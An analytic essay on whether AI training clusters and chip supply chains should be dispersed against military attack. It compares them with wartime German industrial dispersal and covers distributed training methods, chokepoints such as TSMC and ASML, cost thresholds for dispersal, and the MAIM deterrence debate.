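Developers have probably run larger jobs than Grok 4 since then, which would make the gap wider now. It is encouraging that the penalty falls as models get larger, but nobody has shown publicly that this continues over another three or four factors of ten. A penalty of 1 or 2 percent in loss would be easy to overlook in a small experiment, but it could add weeks to a frontier developer's training run.

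### What developers already do

Google has publicly gone furthest in splitting training runs across sites. It trained Gemini 2.5 across several data-center buildings, which Epoch AI suspects numbered two to four and were close together. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the first Gemini model also trained in more than one data center, but Google has not revealed how many there were or how far apart. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. None of these reports gives the speed lost. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart and reported about 96 percent of the efficiency of training at a single site.

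Microsoft is building a network to train across distant regions. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. That is about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for the 10-gigawatt network, but the two figures are hard to compare because Microsoft's cables may cover more routes and carry other traffic. Even if a 10-gigawatt training network cost $10 billion, it would add only about 4 percent to the $240 billion cost of buildings and chips.

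The main reason to split a run is to get more electricity. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a single American campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, while a network of sites could have 2 to 45. Utilities can take more than 55 months to process a request to connect 200 megawatts or more. Smaller sites near existing power plants may avoid part of that wait.

Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can get the power. Long cables add places where a run can fail, and each site needs its own permits. A future training method might also need much more communication between chips, which would favor companies that had kept their chips together.

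Some pessimism about split training is about projects that must persuade strangers to lend chips, a problem that a large company or government dispersing its own chips doesn't have. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls projects with many independent contributors "decentralised" and uses "distributed" for distant sites under one coordinator. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that internet projects are growing about twentyfold a year but probably won't gather frontier amounts of computing this decade.

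### Four separate costs

The efficiency cost of splitting a run has several parts, and a developer can often reduce one by paying more of another.

Idle chips are the most visible part of the slowdown. If the sites synchronize at every step, a developer can keep waiting time to about 5 percent by buying fast links. In the 12-billion-parameter test of Decoupled DiLoCo, waiting time was close to zero on links hundreds of times slower than the 1.2-terabit links in the worked example.

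Loose synchronization may instead require extra computation to reach the same quality. Evidence from small models suggests an increase of zero to 10 percent for two to four sites, and more for eight. A run that synchronizes at every step needs no extra computation, because averaging the updates gives the same result wherever the chips are. The idle time and the extra computation are therefore mostly alternatives, so adding them would overstate the loss.

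Suppose a company divides a 1-gigawatt cluster among four sites in a ring, each 1,000 kilometers from the next. At Epoch AI's prices, the buildings and chips would cost about $24 billion, and 4,000 kilometers of new trench would add about $210 million, or 0.9 percent. A company that can lease existing fiber would pay less. One pair of fibers can carry about 51 terabits a second, about twice the 24 terabits a second that would hold the waiting time to 5 percent for a trillion-parameter model.

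The cost of duplicated staff and spare parts is the least certain, since none of these studies estimates it. Dispersed German aircraft plants needed about 20 percent more workers, but a data center employs few people relative to its cost, so a similar increase would matter less. Spares are easier to estimate. Suppose chips fail at random and a single site expects 100 failures before its next delivery. It might stock 120 spares to be reasonably safe. Four sites that each expect 25 failures would need about 35 spares apiece for the same safety, because random variation is proportionally larger when the expected number is small. The total would be 140 spares instead of 120, and 20 extra chips are a trivial expense for a cluster with hundreds of thousands.

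Skilled engineers may be harder to duplicate than chips. A split run needs people who can find out why one site has slowed down when the cause may be at another site or in the cable. Sites built at different times may also have different chips. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested this with two generations of Google's own chips, where the slowest groups ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and added some random variation in speed. The chips did useful work 84 percent of the time when every group had to wait for the others, and 100 percent of the time when they did not have to wait, with about the same test scores.

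### Reinforcement learning

The calculations so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely.

In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes to generating attempts at tasks, which resembles serving a model to users. Each attempt needs one copy of the model on a small group of chips, and chips working on different attempts don't need to exchange data. A distant site can therefore generate attempts on its own and send back only the text and the scores. Epoch AI expects much of the computation in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to generating attempts and producing synthetic training data, both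 of which are easier to spread across sites than pretraining. It treats a run of pure pretraining as the worst case.

For example, a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each contain 10 billion tokens. At 8 bytes for each token and the probability the model gave it, they take up 80 gigabytes, which a 12-gigabit link carries in under a minute. Sending a new version of the trillion-parameter model to the generating site takes longer, about 22 minutes for 2 terabytes. Meanwhile, the site can keep producing attempts with the old version, but these may be less useful to learn from, so a developer would not want the site's version to fall too far behind.

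Generating attempts at several sites does not fully disperse the run. If four outlying sites generate the attempts and a fifth does the training, losing one of the four reduces the supply of attempts by a quarter, but losing the fifth stops training until another site takes over from a saved copy. The generating sites duplicate one another, but the system as a whole is still subdivided unless at least one other site is equipped to train.

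### Losing a site during a run

When a site drops out of a tightly synchronized run, the others cannot complete the average, so they stop. The software has to detect the loss, remove the missing site from the ring, and restart with the remaining copies. It may also have to go back to the last checkpoint, a saved state of the whole run, and repeat the work since then. Losing one cable is less serious in a ring, because the sites can send data around the other way, but losing two can cut a site off.

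Losing a site may stop the run only briefly if the operator has prepared. Each of the four sites holds a complete copy of the model, so losing one does not destroy the work. Suppose one of four equal sites is lost halfway through a 100-day run and nothing replaces it. The remaining 50 days of work take 67 days at three-quarters of the speed, so the run finishes after about 117 days. With eight sites, it would finish after about 107. A restart of a few hours hardly changes either figure. If all the chips had been at the lost site, the run would have stopped until the operator found another cluster.

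Loosely synchronized runs can continue without some of their chips, but only with the right software. Douillard and colleagues reported in 2023 that DiLoCo still learned well when some groups of chips became unavailable. But in the original method, the groups wait for each other when they merge their updates, so one slow or missing group can hold up the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* calls that step brittle for this reason, and proposes an approximate form of merging, which it tests on models of up to about a billion parameters.

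In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchronizer merges whatever updates it has received, even if they come from only one group. It gives missing groups no weight and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text since the last merge. When a group comes back after a long absence, it copies the current model and training state from a healthy group while the others keep working. For a trillion-parameter model, this copy is about 6 terabytes and takes a little over an hour on a 12-gigabit-per-second link.

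The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested this by simulating chip failures. Each chip failed about once a year, so a system of 1.2 million chips had a failure roughly every 26 seconds. Standard training used 58 percent of available chip time for useful work, with software that could drop failed chips and continue. Training on eight loosely linked groups of chips used 88 percent, and at least one group was always training. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 88 and 98 percent. Douillard's announcement gives 27 percent for standard training with 1.2 million chips, but that figure is for software that cannot drop failed chips, so it makes the new method look better than it should.

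This test represents small, frequent failures, the kind that most favor the loose method. If one site is lost permanently, the loose method saves a few hours compared with a well-prepared tight run. It saves more if attacks or power cuts interrupt sites every day, because a tight run would then stop and restart repeatedly.

The loose method also makes it easier to add replacement chips. In an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, the team increased the number of groups from 4 to 16 for half of the computation. The run finished in 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for standard training with the same extra chips. The best possible result was 50 percent. A developer that lost a site but had spare chips elsewhere could therefore add them without stopping the run.

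The synchronizer is a possible weak point. It runs on ordinary processors, which the team considers very reliable, and the design assumes it survives when groups of chips fail. If it ran at a single site and an attacker destroyed that site, the other groups could keep training their own copies for a while but could not merge them. The operator would then have to start a new synchronizer from a checkpoint. Keeping a spare at another site, with recent checkpoints, would cost little compared with the training chips.

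## Where the comparison with AI compute holds and where it fails

A developer with the right software can keep a training run going after losing a site, whereas dispersed German aircraft plants stopped once trains no longer brought them parts. In other respects, owners of AI clusters would face much the same problems as wartime manufacturers. The table compares AI training sites with German industries that could disperse and one that mostly could not.

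| | German bearings and aircraft | German synthetic fuel | AI training sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| What concentrated them | Costly tooling, skilled workers | Equipment that had to share pipes | Fast networks, large grid connections |
| What could move | Machine tools and jigs | Very little | Racks of chips |
| What tied them to a place | Workers and suppliers nearby | Pipes, reactors, coal and power | Power supply and cooling |
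| What stocks bridged the gap | Stored bearings and parts | About six months of fuel | Finished models, which do not run out |
| How long recovery took | One to four months for most aircraft plants, about a year for Schweinfurt | Days for partial output, until the next raid | Unknown for a large cluster; over seven months for Amazon's UAE data centers |
| What linked dispersed sites | Railroads | No practical link for hydrogen | Optical fiber |

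### Chips and machine tools

A rack of AI chips, like a grinding machine, can do the same work in any building that meets its needs. Vogt and Kollars write in their Modern War Institute article that each rack draws over 100 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt data center holds fewer than 1,000 of them, and trucks could carry them all. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* estimates that building such a center takes about 2,700 tons of copper and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel, nearly all of which would stay behind. But at the prices Epoch AI used for its 10-gigawatt network, an owner who saved the racks would keep about five-eighths of the investment.

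It would be harder to find buildings for AI racks than it was for German machine tools. The textile mills and streetcar sheds that housed the dispersed tools already had enough electricity to run them, but few empty buildings could power and cool a thousand racks.

Chips also lose value faster than machine tools. A grinding machine that spent seven months out of use was about as valuable afterward as before. The computing capacity of the largest AI site has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, a company that spent seven months moving the largest cluster could end up with half the capacity of the new largest site, even if it lost no chips.

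### Power supply and cooling

The power supply and cooling are more like the fixed parts of an oil plant, and some of their components take years to replace. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that the wait for large transformers was 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and is now three to five years for the biggest. The International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports the agency's survey of industry leaders, which found waits of up to four years, twice as long as in 2021. Only two American plants can make the large units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

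These waits overstate how long a government would need to restore one damaged site, because customers spend much of that time in a queue. A factory that makes 100 transformers a year and has 300 on order will quote a new customer three years, but it could give a priority customer the next suitable one within weeks. Germany gave its oil plants this kind of priority in 1944. Priority delays other customers, and it works for a few sites but not for dozens at once. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends a national reserve of important grid equipment, which would serve the same purpose as the German army's bearing stocks. But large transformers often suit only particular substations, so some spares might not fit.

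The comparison with oil plants is also limited, because a planned AI campus is much easier to divide than a planned oil plant. A small hydrogenation plant needed nearly all the equipment of a large one, which made its fuel expensive. Ten 100-megawatt data centers need ten substations instead of one large one, but they can power as many chips as a single one-gigawatt campus at a fairly modest extra cost.

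### Fiber and railroads

Dispersed aircraft plants needed trains to bring wings and engines. The trains required locomotives and coal and competed with the army for space on the track. Dispersed AI sites need to exchange only data, which can travel over fiber. New fiber between four sites would add about 1 percent to the cost of a gigawatt cluster.

An enemy can still cut the cables between sites. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that when Iran's security chief threatened Gulf data centers in October 2026, he also named the subsea cables that connect to them. Crews can usually splice a land cable much faster than they can rebuild a railroad bridge, and sites joined in a ring can route traffic around a single break. Subsea repairs need a ship, so a training run split between an island and the mainland would be more vulnerable to a cut than one split between two inland cities.

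German plants had a buffer that a tightly synchronized training run lacks. An assembly shop with a month's supply of engines could work for a month after the trains stopped. Nobody can stockpile the updates for a future training step, because the chips have not computed them yet. Loose synchronization restores part of the buffer, but the copies of the model drift apart the longer they train alone, so it probably works better when a cable is out for hours than for weeks.

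### Finished models as a stock

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Its developer can keep copies in several countries, and an attack on the campus where it was trained would not destroy them. A bearing could go into only one machine, so each one installed reduced the stock. Germany also used up its weapons quickly. In February 1944 it lost about as many aircraft as its factories delivered, so any gap in production soon weakened the air force. Running a model does not use it up, so a strike that stops new training leaves existing models intact.

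That is the largest difference in the defender's favor, but it has conditions. The developer still needs chips to run the model, and may not have enough if it served its users from the campus it lost. To resume training, it also needs the latest checkpoint, the training data and the software at another site. Some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf permanently lost data because they had kept it in one place. Extra copies also give thieves more places to steal from, so a developer that fears espionage more than bombs may keep very few.

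Models also become outdated. Suppose two rivals each produce a better model every six months, and an attack stops one of them from training for a year. Its users still have the existing models, but it falls two models behind its rival. The delay might hardly affect a bank that uses AI to read loan applications, but it could matter much more to a government that relies on AI to find flaws in its computer systems before an enemy does.

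### Better algorithms as redesign

German engineers eased the bearing shortage by designing machines that needed fewer or simpler bearings. AI developers can similarly look for training methods that reach the same result with less computation. Suppose that each year, such improvements halve the computation needed. A company that loses half its chips in an attack could, a year later, train a model as good as the best it could have trained before the attack.

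If a company lost half its chips and algorithms became twice as efficient over the next year, it could then do as much as before the loss. A rival that kept all its chips and used the same algorithms could do twice as much, so the company would still be a year behind. Being behind a rival mattered less for bearings, because a machine with a plain sleeve bearing still worked whatever the enemy used. A shortage of chips might make researchers look harder for ways to use less compute, but it would also slow them down, because they test new methods by training models. The Germans found savings partly because designers had been using better bearings than their machines required. Nobody knows whether AI training has as much waste that is easy to remove.

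### What another site buys against drones

Dispersal greatly increased the losses an attacker would suffer, because each additional target required another raid. At Schweinfurt in October 1943 most of the bombs missed, and the Americans lost a fifth of the attacking force. If the same plants had stood in five towns far apart, attacking each town once would have meant losing 300 bombers at October's rate, or 80 percent of the average number the Eighth Air Force had ready in September.

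Cheap, accurate drones weaken that effect. Suppose an attacker can close a data center of any size for $10 million. Splitting a gigawatt cluster among four sites would then cost the attacker another $30 million, while the fiber to join the sites would cost the owner about $210 million. The $10 million is an invented figure, but it would have to exceed about $70 million before dispersal cost the attacker more than the owner.

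An owner can lose that exchange and still gain by dispersing, because an extra site limits how much work one attack can stop. But as Yandex found, an extra site adds little protection if the same drones can reach it in the same week. A site beyond the drones' range may keep working throughout the war, unless that range grows, as the bombers' range did after Focke-Wulf moved east of Berlin.

A drone also carries far less explosive than a formation of bombers, so a large campus may lose one hall and keep the rest, as happened at Kaluga. This favors spacing out the buildings and giving each its own power and cooling, much as the German Air Ministry spaced out its aircraft factories before the war. The owner would get some of the benefit of dispersal without long cables or a second staff.

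Large sites are hard to hide from satellites, but from above, a data hall that trains models looks much like one that serves them. An attacker today would find the site more easily than the Allies found the forest factories, but might misjudge the effect of a strike just as badly.

### Is a training campus the counterpart of Schweinfurt?

The argument for choosing the campus is that losing it stops a training run immediately, and the owner probably could not rent a replacement of that size. That makes the campus a chokepoint for a company that does most of its training there.

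The comparison with Schweinfurt is much weaker for a whole country. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by ColoradoBiz, puts American data center capacity at about 24 gigawatts. New Carlisle, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest AI site, has just over 1 gigawatt, or about 4 percent of that. Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings. New Carlisle's share of AI computing is higher than 4 percent, because the 24 gigawatts include ordinary data centers. But for its share to reach half, all American AI data centers would have to total only about 2 gigawatts, and the two largest alone come close to that. An AI campus is more like the Messerschmitt plant at Regensburg, which was a major producer alongside several others.

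### Advanced chip plants

Many industries needed bearings, and few plants made them. Advanced chips fit that description better than a campus does. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips designed by other firms, such as Nvidia. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC had 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips.

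TSMC says it keeps its newest manufacturing process in Taiwan because a new process needs close integration with research and development (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Similarly, the bearing industry stayed in Schweinfurt because of its skilled workers. Some governments already plan around this kind of concentration. According to Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026), American officials have considered evacuating TSMC's engineers if China invades, and officials and research institutes in the United States, China and Taiwan hold war games about the plants.

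The plants are in several Taiwanese cities, including Hsinchu, Tainan and Kaohsiung, so damage to one would not stop the rest. But they all rely on Taiwan's electricity supply, much of which is generated from imported gas. In April, when war was disrupting gas supplies from the Middle East, TSMC told investors that Taiwan had secured enough gas to last through at least May.

SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. A new process takes longer, five to seven years from development to high-volume production, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

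Other estimates of construction time vary widely. Chip plants built from 1990 to 2020 took an average of 654 days from groundbreaking to production in Taiwan and 736 in the United States, according to a count of 635 plants cited by TrendForce. The engineering company Exyte estimates 19 months for Taiwan and 38 for the United States, at twice the cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte's American figure is probably higher because it includes permits and design, and because the older average covers many simpler plants. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about five years, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* says the company expects later ones there to take close to its usual two years. Experienced builders with a prepared site could therefore replace a plant and bring it to full production in perhaps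 three years, if they could get the machines.

Schweinfurt recovered faster because most of its machines survived. A chip plant's machines probably would not, since they work in filtered air and place features to within a few billionths of a meter. Dust and shaking that a grinding machine could withstand might ruin them.

### Slack in logic, memory and packaging

The stage with the most concentrated production may not be the one that would limit AI first. In an AI chip, a process called advanced packaging joins a logic chip, which does the calculating, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic.

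Advanced logic production therefore has slack, as many German factories did when they worked a single shift. If half the world's advanced logic capacity disappeared, making as many AI chips as in 2025 would take about a quarter of what remained, and governments could give them priority over phone chips. The tenth of capacity outside TSMC is nearly as large as the 12 percent that AI used in 2025, but this comparison is too optimistic, because AI's share has probably grown since then and a rival's plant cannot make a chip designed for TSMC's process without extensive redesign.

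Memory has almost no such slack, but more than one company makes it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Losing SK Hynix would cut the supply of new AI chips by roughly half until the others expanded, which they might do fairly quickly, since Samsung's share was only 15 percent a year earlier. Each company may have several plants, in which case losing one plant would do less harm.

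Packaging seems easier to expand. The estimates Epoch AI uses put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly five times as much. A country that wanted to duplicate one stage quickly could reasonably start with packaging, though it would still need memory and logic chips to package.

### Lithography machines

Measured by market share alone, the narrowest chokepoint is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. ASML (2026) puts its capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans 30 percent more for 2027, or about 85. Its suppliers are specialized too. Chipmaking also depends on German optics, Japanese chemicals and American design software, according to War on the Rocks. A second assembly plant for lithography machines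 would therefore not remove every chokepoint.

EUV machines take more than a year to arrive after they are ordered, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML has been cutting the time to build and test each one from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. Much of the remaining wait is time spent in a queue, as with transformers, and customers are already looking to place orders for 2029 and 2030. A plant rebuilding after an attack could get machines sooner if other customers gave up their places.

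Losing ASML's factory would have little immediate effect on AI, because the machines the company has already sold would keep printing chips. They would still need parts and maintenance from ASML, which made about 30 percent of its sales from service and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026. Without parts and maintenance, chip output would probably decline gradually, and new plants could not open.

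### The closest match

| Facility | Largest share | What continues after its loss | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | About 1 of 24 gigawatts in the United States | Other campuses, finished models | Up to two years, if power equipment is available |
| Advanced logic plants | TSMC, about 90 percent | Installed chips | About three to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory plants | SK Hynix, 50 percent | Installed chips, two rivals' output | About two years to build an average chip plant, plus time to reach full output |
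| EUV lithography | ASML, 100 percent | Installed machines | Over a year per machine at present; unknown for the factory |

TSMC's plants are the closest match to Schweinfurt, because they make a very large share of an essential component and depend on skills that are hard to move. They would be much harder to restore than Schweinfurt's plants were, but losing them would take longer to affect AI training than losing a campus. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, so deliveries could continue for up to four months if the packaging plants and the unfinished chips survived. Existing clusters would keep training after deliveries stopped. Germany's existing tanks also kept their bearings, but the army had to replace tanks lost in battle, whereas chips can work for years.

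The long-term loss could still be far greater. If the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, a three-year halt in production would leave it at an eighth of what it would have been. Destroying a single campus could not have that effect. The loss would also reach well beyond the country under attack, including to any attacker that depends on the same chips, because TSMC supplies customers around the world, while Schweinfurt mainly supplied Germany.

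Unlike the bearing makers, TSMC has begun to disperse before any attack. It plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2025 that the state would eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for its newest and later generations of chips, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC US chip production may soon only be three years behind Taiwan*. That share would exceed the 12 percent of advanced logic that AI used in 2025.

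TSMC's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much making chips overseas adds to its costs. The company expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. Production costs are now about 32 percent of revenue, so a drop of 3 to 4 points would raise the average cost of its output by about a tenth. If a fifth of that output came from overseas, each overseas chip would cost about 50 percent more to make than a Taiwanese one. TSMC is also building 13 more plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan, so much of its production will remain on the island even after the company takes on the extra cost of overseas plants.

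## Whether the United States or China would disperse its AI clusters

TSMC is paying for plants in Arizona although Taiwan has not been attacked. The United States and China could likewise spread their AI clusters over more sites in peacetime. Whether that would be worthwhile depends mainly on how likely an attack is, how many sites it could disable, and how much computing power splitting the clusters would waste.

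### When dispersal pays

Suppose a country can have either one large cluster that produces 100 units of computing a year or five equal sites that together produce 90, because splitting the work reduces output by 10 percent. Each year there is at most one attack, which has probability *p* under either arrangement. An attack stops every site it hits for six months, while undamaged sites keep working at their usual rate.

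An attack costs the single cluster half a year's output, so it produces 100 − 50*p* units on average. Each of the five sites produces 18 units a year and loses 9 if the attack stops it. If the attacker can stop *k* sites, the five together average 90 − 9*kp*. The two arrangements are equal when

*p* = 10 / (50 − 9*k*)

If the attacker can hit one site, dispersal is worthwhile once the yearly chance of attack exceeds 10/41, or about 24 percent. If it can hit three, the threshold is 10/23, or about 43 percent. If it can hit all five, the threshold is 200 percent, so dispersal is never worthwhile.

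More generally, if splitting reduces output by a fraction *c*, the threshold is 2*c* / (1 − (1 − *c*)*k*/5). The table shows how the threshold varies.

| Output lost by splitting | Attack stops one site | Attack stops three sites | Attack stops all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.5% a year | 4.9% a year | Never pays |
| 5 percent | 12% | 23% | Never pays |
| 10 percent | 24% | 43% | Never pays |
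| 20 percent | 48% | 77% | Never pays |

Based on estimates for training across sites, a developer that buys fast links may well lose closer to 5 percent than 10, although nobody has published a test at frontier scale. Cutting the loss from 10 percent to 5 halves the threat level at which dispersal becomes worthwhile, so better software for split training could strengthen the case for dispersal as much as a doubling of the threat would.

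The length of the outage matters just as much. If an attack stopped a site for a year, every threshold in the table would halve. Amazon's data centers in the UAE were still not back to normal after seven months. But a few drones might close only half of a large campus while still closing all of a small site. In that case, the threshold at a 10 percent efficiency loss would rise to 10/16, or about 63 percent.

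### Deterrence and close races

The calculation assumes that dispersal does not change the chance of attack, but an attacker may decide that stopping a fifth of a rival's computing is not worth a war. With this deterrent effect, dispersal could raise average output even if an attack would hit all five sites, which it could never do otherwise. For example, if dispersal halved the chance of attack, it would raise average output in the five-hit case once the chance of attack on a single cluster exceeded about 36 percent a year. Even if dispersal prevented every attack, the country would still lose 10 units a year, so its average output would rise only if the single cluster had faced more than a 20 percent annual chance of attack.

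Average output is also a poor measure in a close race. Losing 10 percent of computing is like losing about five weeks a year. A country four weeks ahead of a rival would lose its lead if it dispersed and the rival did not. If it stayed concentrated, it would keep the lead in any year without an attack. A country six months ahead has more reason to disperse. One attack on its single cluster would erase its lead, whereas with five sites it would lose about ten weeks in a year when an attack stopped one of them. If both countries dispersed and lost the same share of their computing, neither would gain on the other.

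Some analysts think a short delay matters less than it seems. A July 2026 report by RAND, an American research organization, finds that in plausible scenarios even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. Resilience here mostly means withstanding harm caused by AI itself, so the finding supports dispersing clusters only indirectly. But it weakens the assumption that a country five weeks behind has lost permanently.

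### Who pays and who decides

American companies choose the sites for their clusters and would pay for splitting them. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on clusters this year, roughly 2 percent of the country's GDP. If splitting the clusters wasted a tenth of that, the companies would lose $67 billion worth of computing.

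Much of the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the company. The armed forces now depend on commercial AI to process intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has described his alarm at realizing what would happen if that software stopped working in a war. If an outage harms the country three times as much as it harms the company, the country's threshold in the one-site case is 10/(3 × 41), or about 8 percent a year, compared with 24 percent for the company. If the yearly risk is between those two figures, it makes sense for the company to stay on one site, and the government would have to pay or order it to disperse.

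Companies also choose sites based on factors unrelated to war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists electricity, grid connections, permits, local opposition and capital. Several American counties already have moratoriums on new data centers, and some states are considering them. Building at five sites requires the consent of five communities, so local opposition could stop a dispersal program even if the federal government paid for it. Opposition might sometimes cause dispersal instead, by forcing a company to build several smaller sites because no single place will accept a large one.

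Existing campuses are another obstacle. Jabbour's World Economic Forum article *When data centres become targets* cites an average American construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt. At that price, the buildings and power equipment for a site the size of New Carlisle cost about $12 billion. A company that moved its chips elsewhere would leave nearly all of that behind. The money already spent should not affect the decision by itself, but the company would have to spend a similar amount again to get the same capacity in new places.

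This problem shrinks as the industry grows. If a country's computing capacity doubles every year, today's sites will make up a quarter of the total in two years. A government could therefore leave existing campuses where they are and influence where new ones are built, as the Emirati government seems to be doing.

That works only if the threat gives enough warning. A very large site takes up to two years to build, often after a longer wait for permits and power. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports an estimate that 60 percent of the American data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers the day after the Gulf war began. Even a company with a year's warning would probably have to use buildings it already had.

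### Where American and Chinese clusters stand

American AI computing is already spread across much of the country. The three largest sites by power capacity in Epoch AI's ranking are New Carlisle in Indiana, Colossus 2 in Memphis, and Stargate Abilene in Texas (about 824 megawatts), which are hundreds of miles apart. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that all the large sites it tracks held about 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, so most capacity was in smaller or less visible places.

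The next generation of sites will be spread out too, but each will be far larger. Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026), an unofficial count, lists 55 announced American campuses in 23 states, each of at least a gigawatt. They average about 2.5 gigawatts, and a third of the total is in Texas and Ohio. Developers may never finish many of them. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars mention plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 40,000-acre campus in Utah with its own gas pipeline.

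An individual company is more exposed than the country, because it may do most of its training at one or two of these sites. Some companies use more than one, such as Anthropic, which Epoch AI lists as a user of both New Carlisle and SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. Using both sites could help Anthropic recover from an attack on either, but it does not show that the company could run one training job across them.

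The need for electricity explains this pattern much better than fear of attack. Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of planned American data centers are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed possible sites for large AI data centers by their available power. One of the three best was Pantex in Texas, where the government assembles nuclear weapons. Someone trying to protect AI computing from an enemy would probably not put it beside another high-priority target.

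The US government has also done little to prepare for military attacks on these sites. According to the American Security Project, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data center, because data centers are not one of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

The state has more influence over where data centers are built in China. Since 2022 its "Data in the East, Computing in the West" policy has moved them away from the crowded coast. More than half of the country's planned projects are now in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF research in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). The AI companies DeepSeek and Z.AI are building data centers of a gigawatt or more around Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. BloombergNEF expects the region to overtake Beijing and Shanghai as China's main source of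 computing by 2028.

This looks like dispersal away from China's cities, but it also concentrates new capacity in one part of the country. Inland sites are farther from an enemy's ships and aircraft than Shanghai is, which Chinese planners may regard as a benefit. Their public statements emphasize a different kind of security. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in May, he called for self-reliance in chips and software, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Self-reliance protects China against foreign export controls, but it doesn't protect data centers from physical attack.

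China may still learn to split training runs sooner than the United States, because its individual sites are weaker. Epoch AI puts Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, so matching that site would take about 14 like it. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the infrastructure vendor Introl, reports that a Chinese research network linking 40 cities reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center, a figure that is hard to accept without knowing what the test ran. But if Chinese developers have to combine many modest clusters anyway, they will end up with much of the software and fiber that dispersal requires.

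### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument about attacks on AI clusters favors keeping the clusters vulnerable. It appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if a state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, its rivals would fear domination, or a disaster if the state lost control of the system. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, covertly if possible and by force if necessary. Knowing this, no state would dare to race ahead. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

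"Superintelligence Strategy" advises states to build AI data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. It does not recommend dispersing them. A single large project in a desert fits the paper's strategy because rivals can see it and stop it. The paper also suggests that states agree not to harden their sites, and compares this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses.

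Dispersal would undermine this threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state could train across several sites, move a training run after losing a site, or rebuild. They also doubt that rivals could tell how close a project was to superintelligence. A state considering sabotage could not be sure how great the danger was or whether sabotage would work, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable and its results are fairly certain. One option they describe is for the United States to harden its AI projects, obscure their progress and threaten massive retaliation, though they call this risky.

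In a comment below their article, a defender of the MAIM proposal accepts that a state could escape it by dispersing and hardening its clusters. The commenter argues that states that value stability might agree to keep their computing centralized even after they no longer need to, and that rivals might come to see dispersal itself as an act of war.

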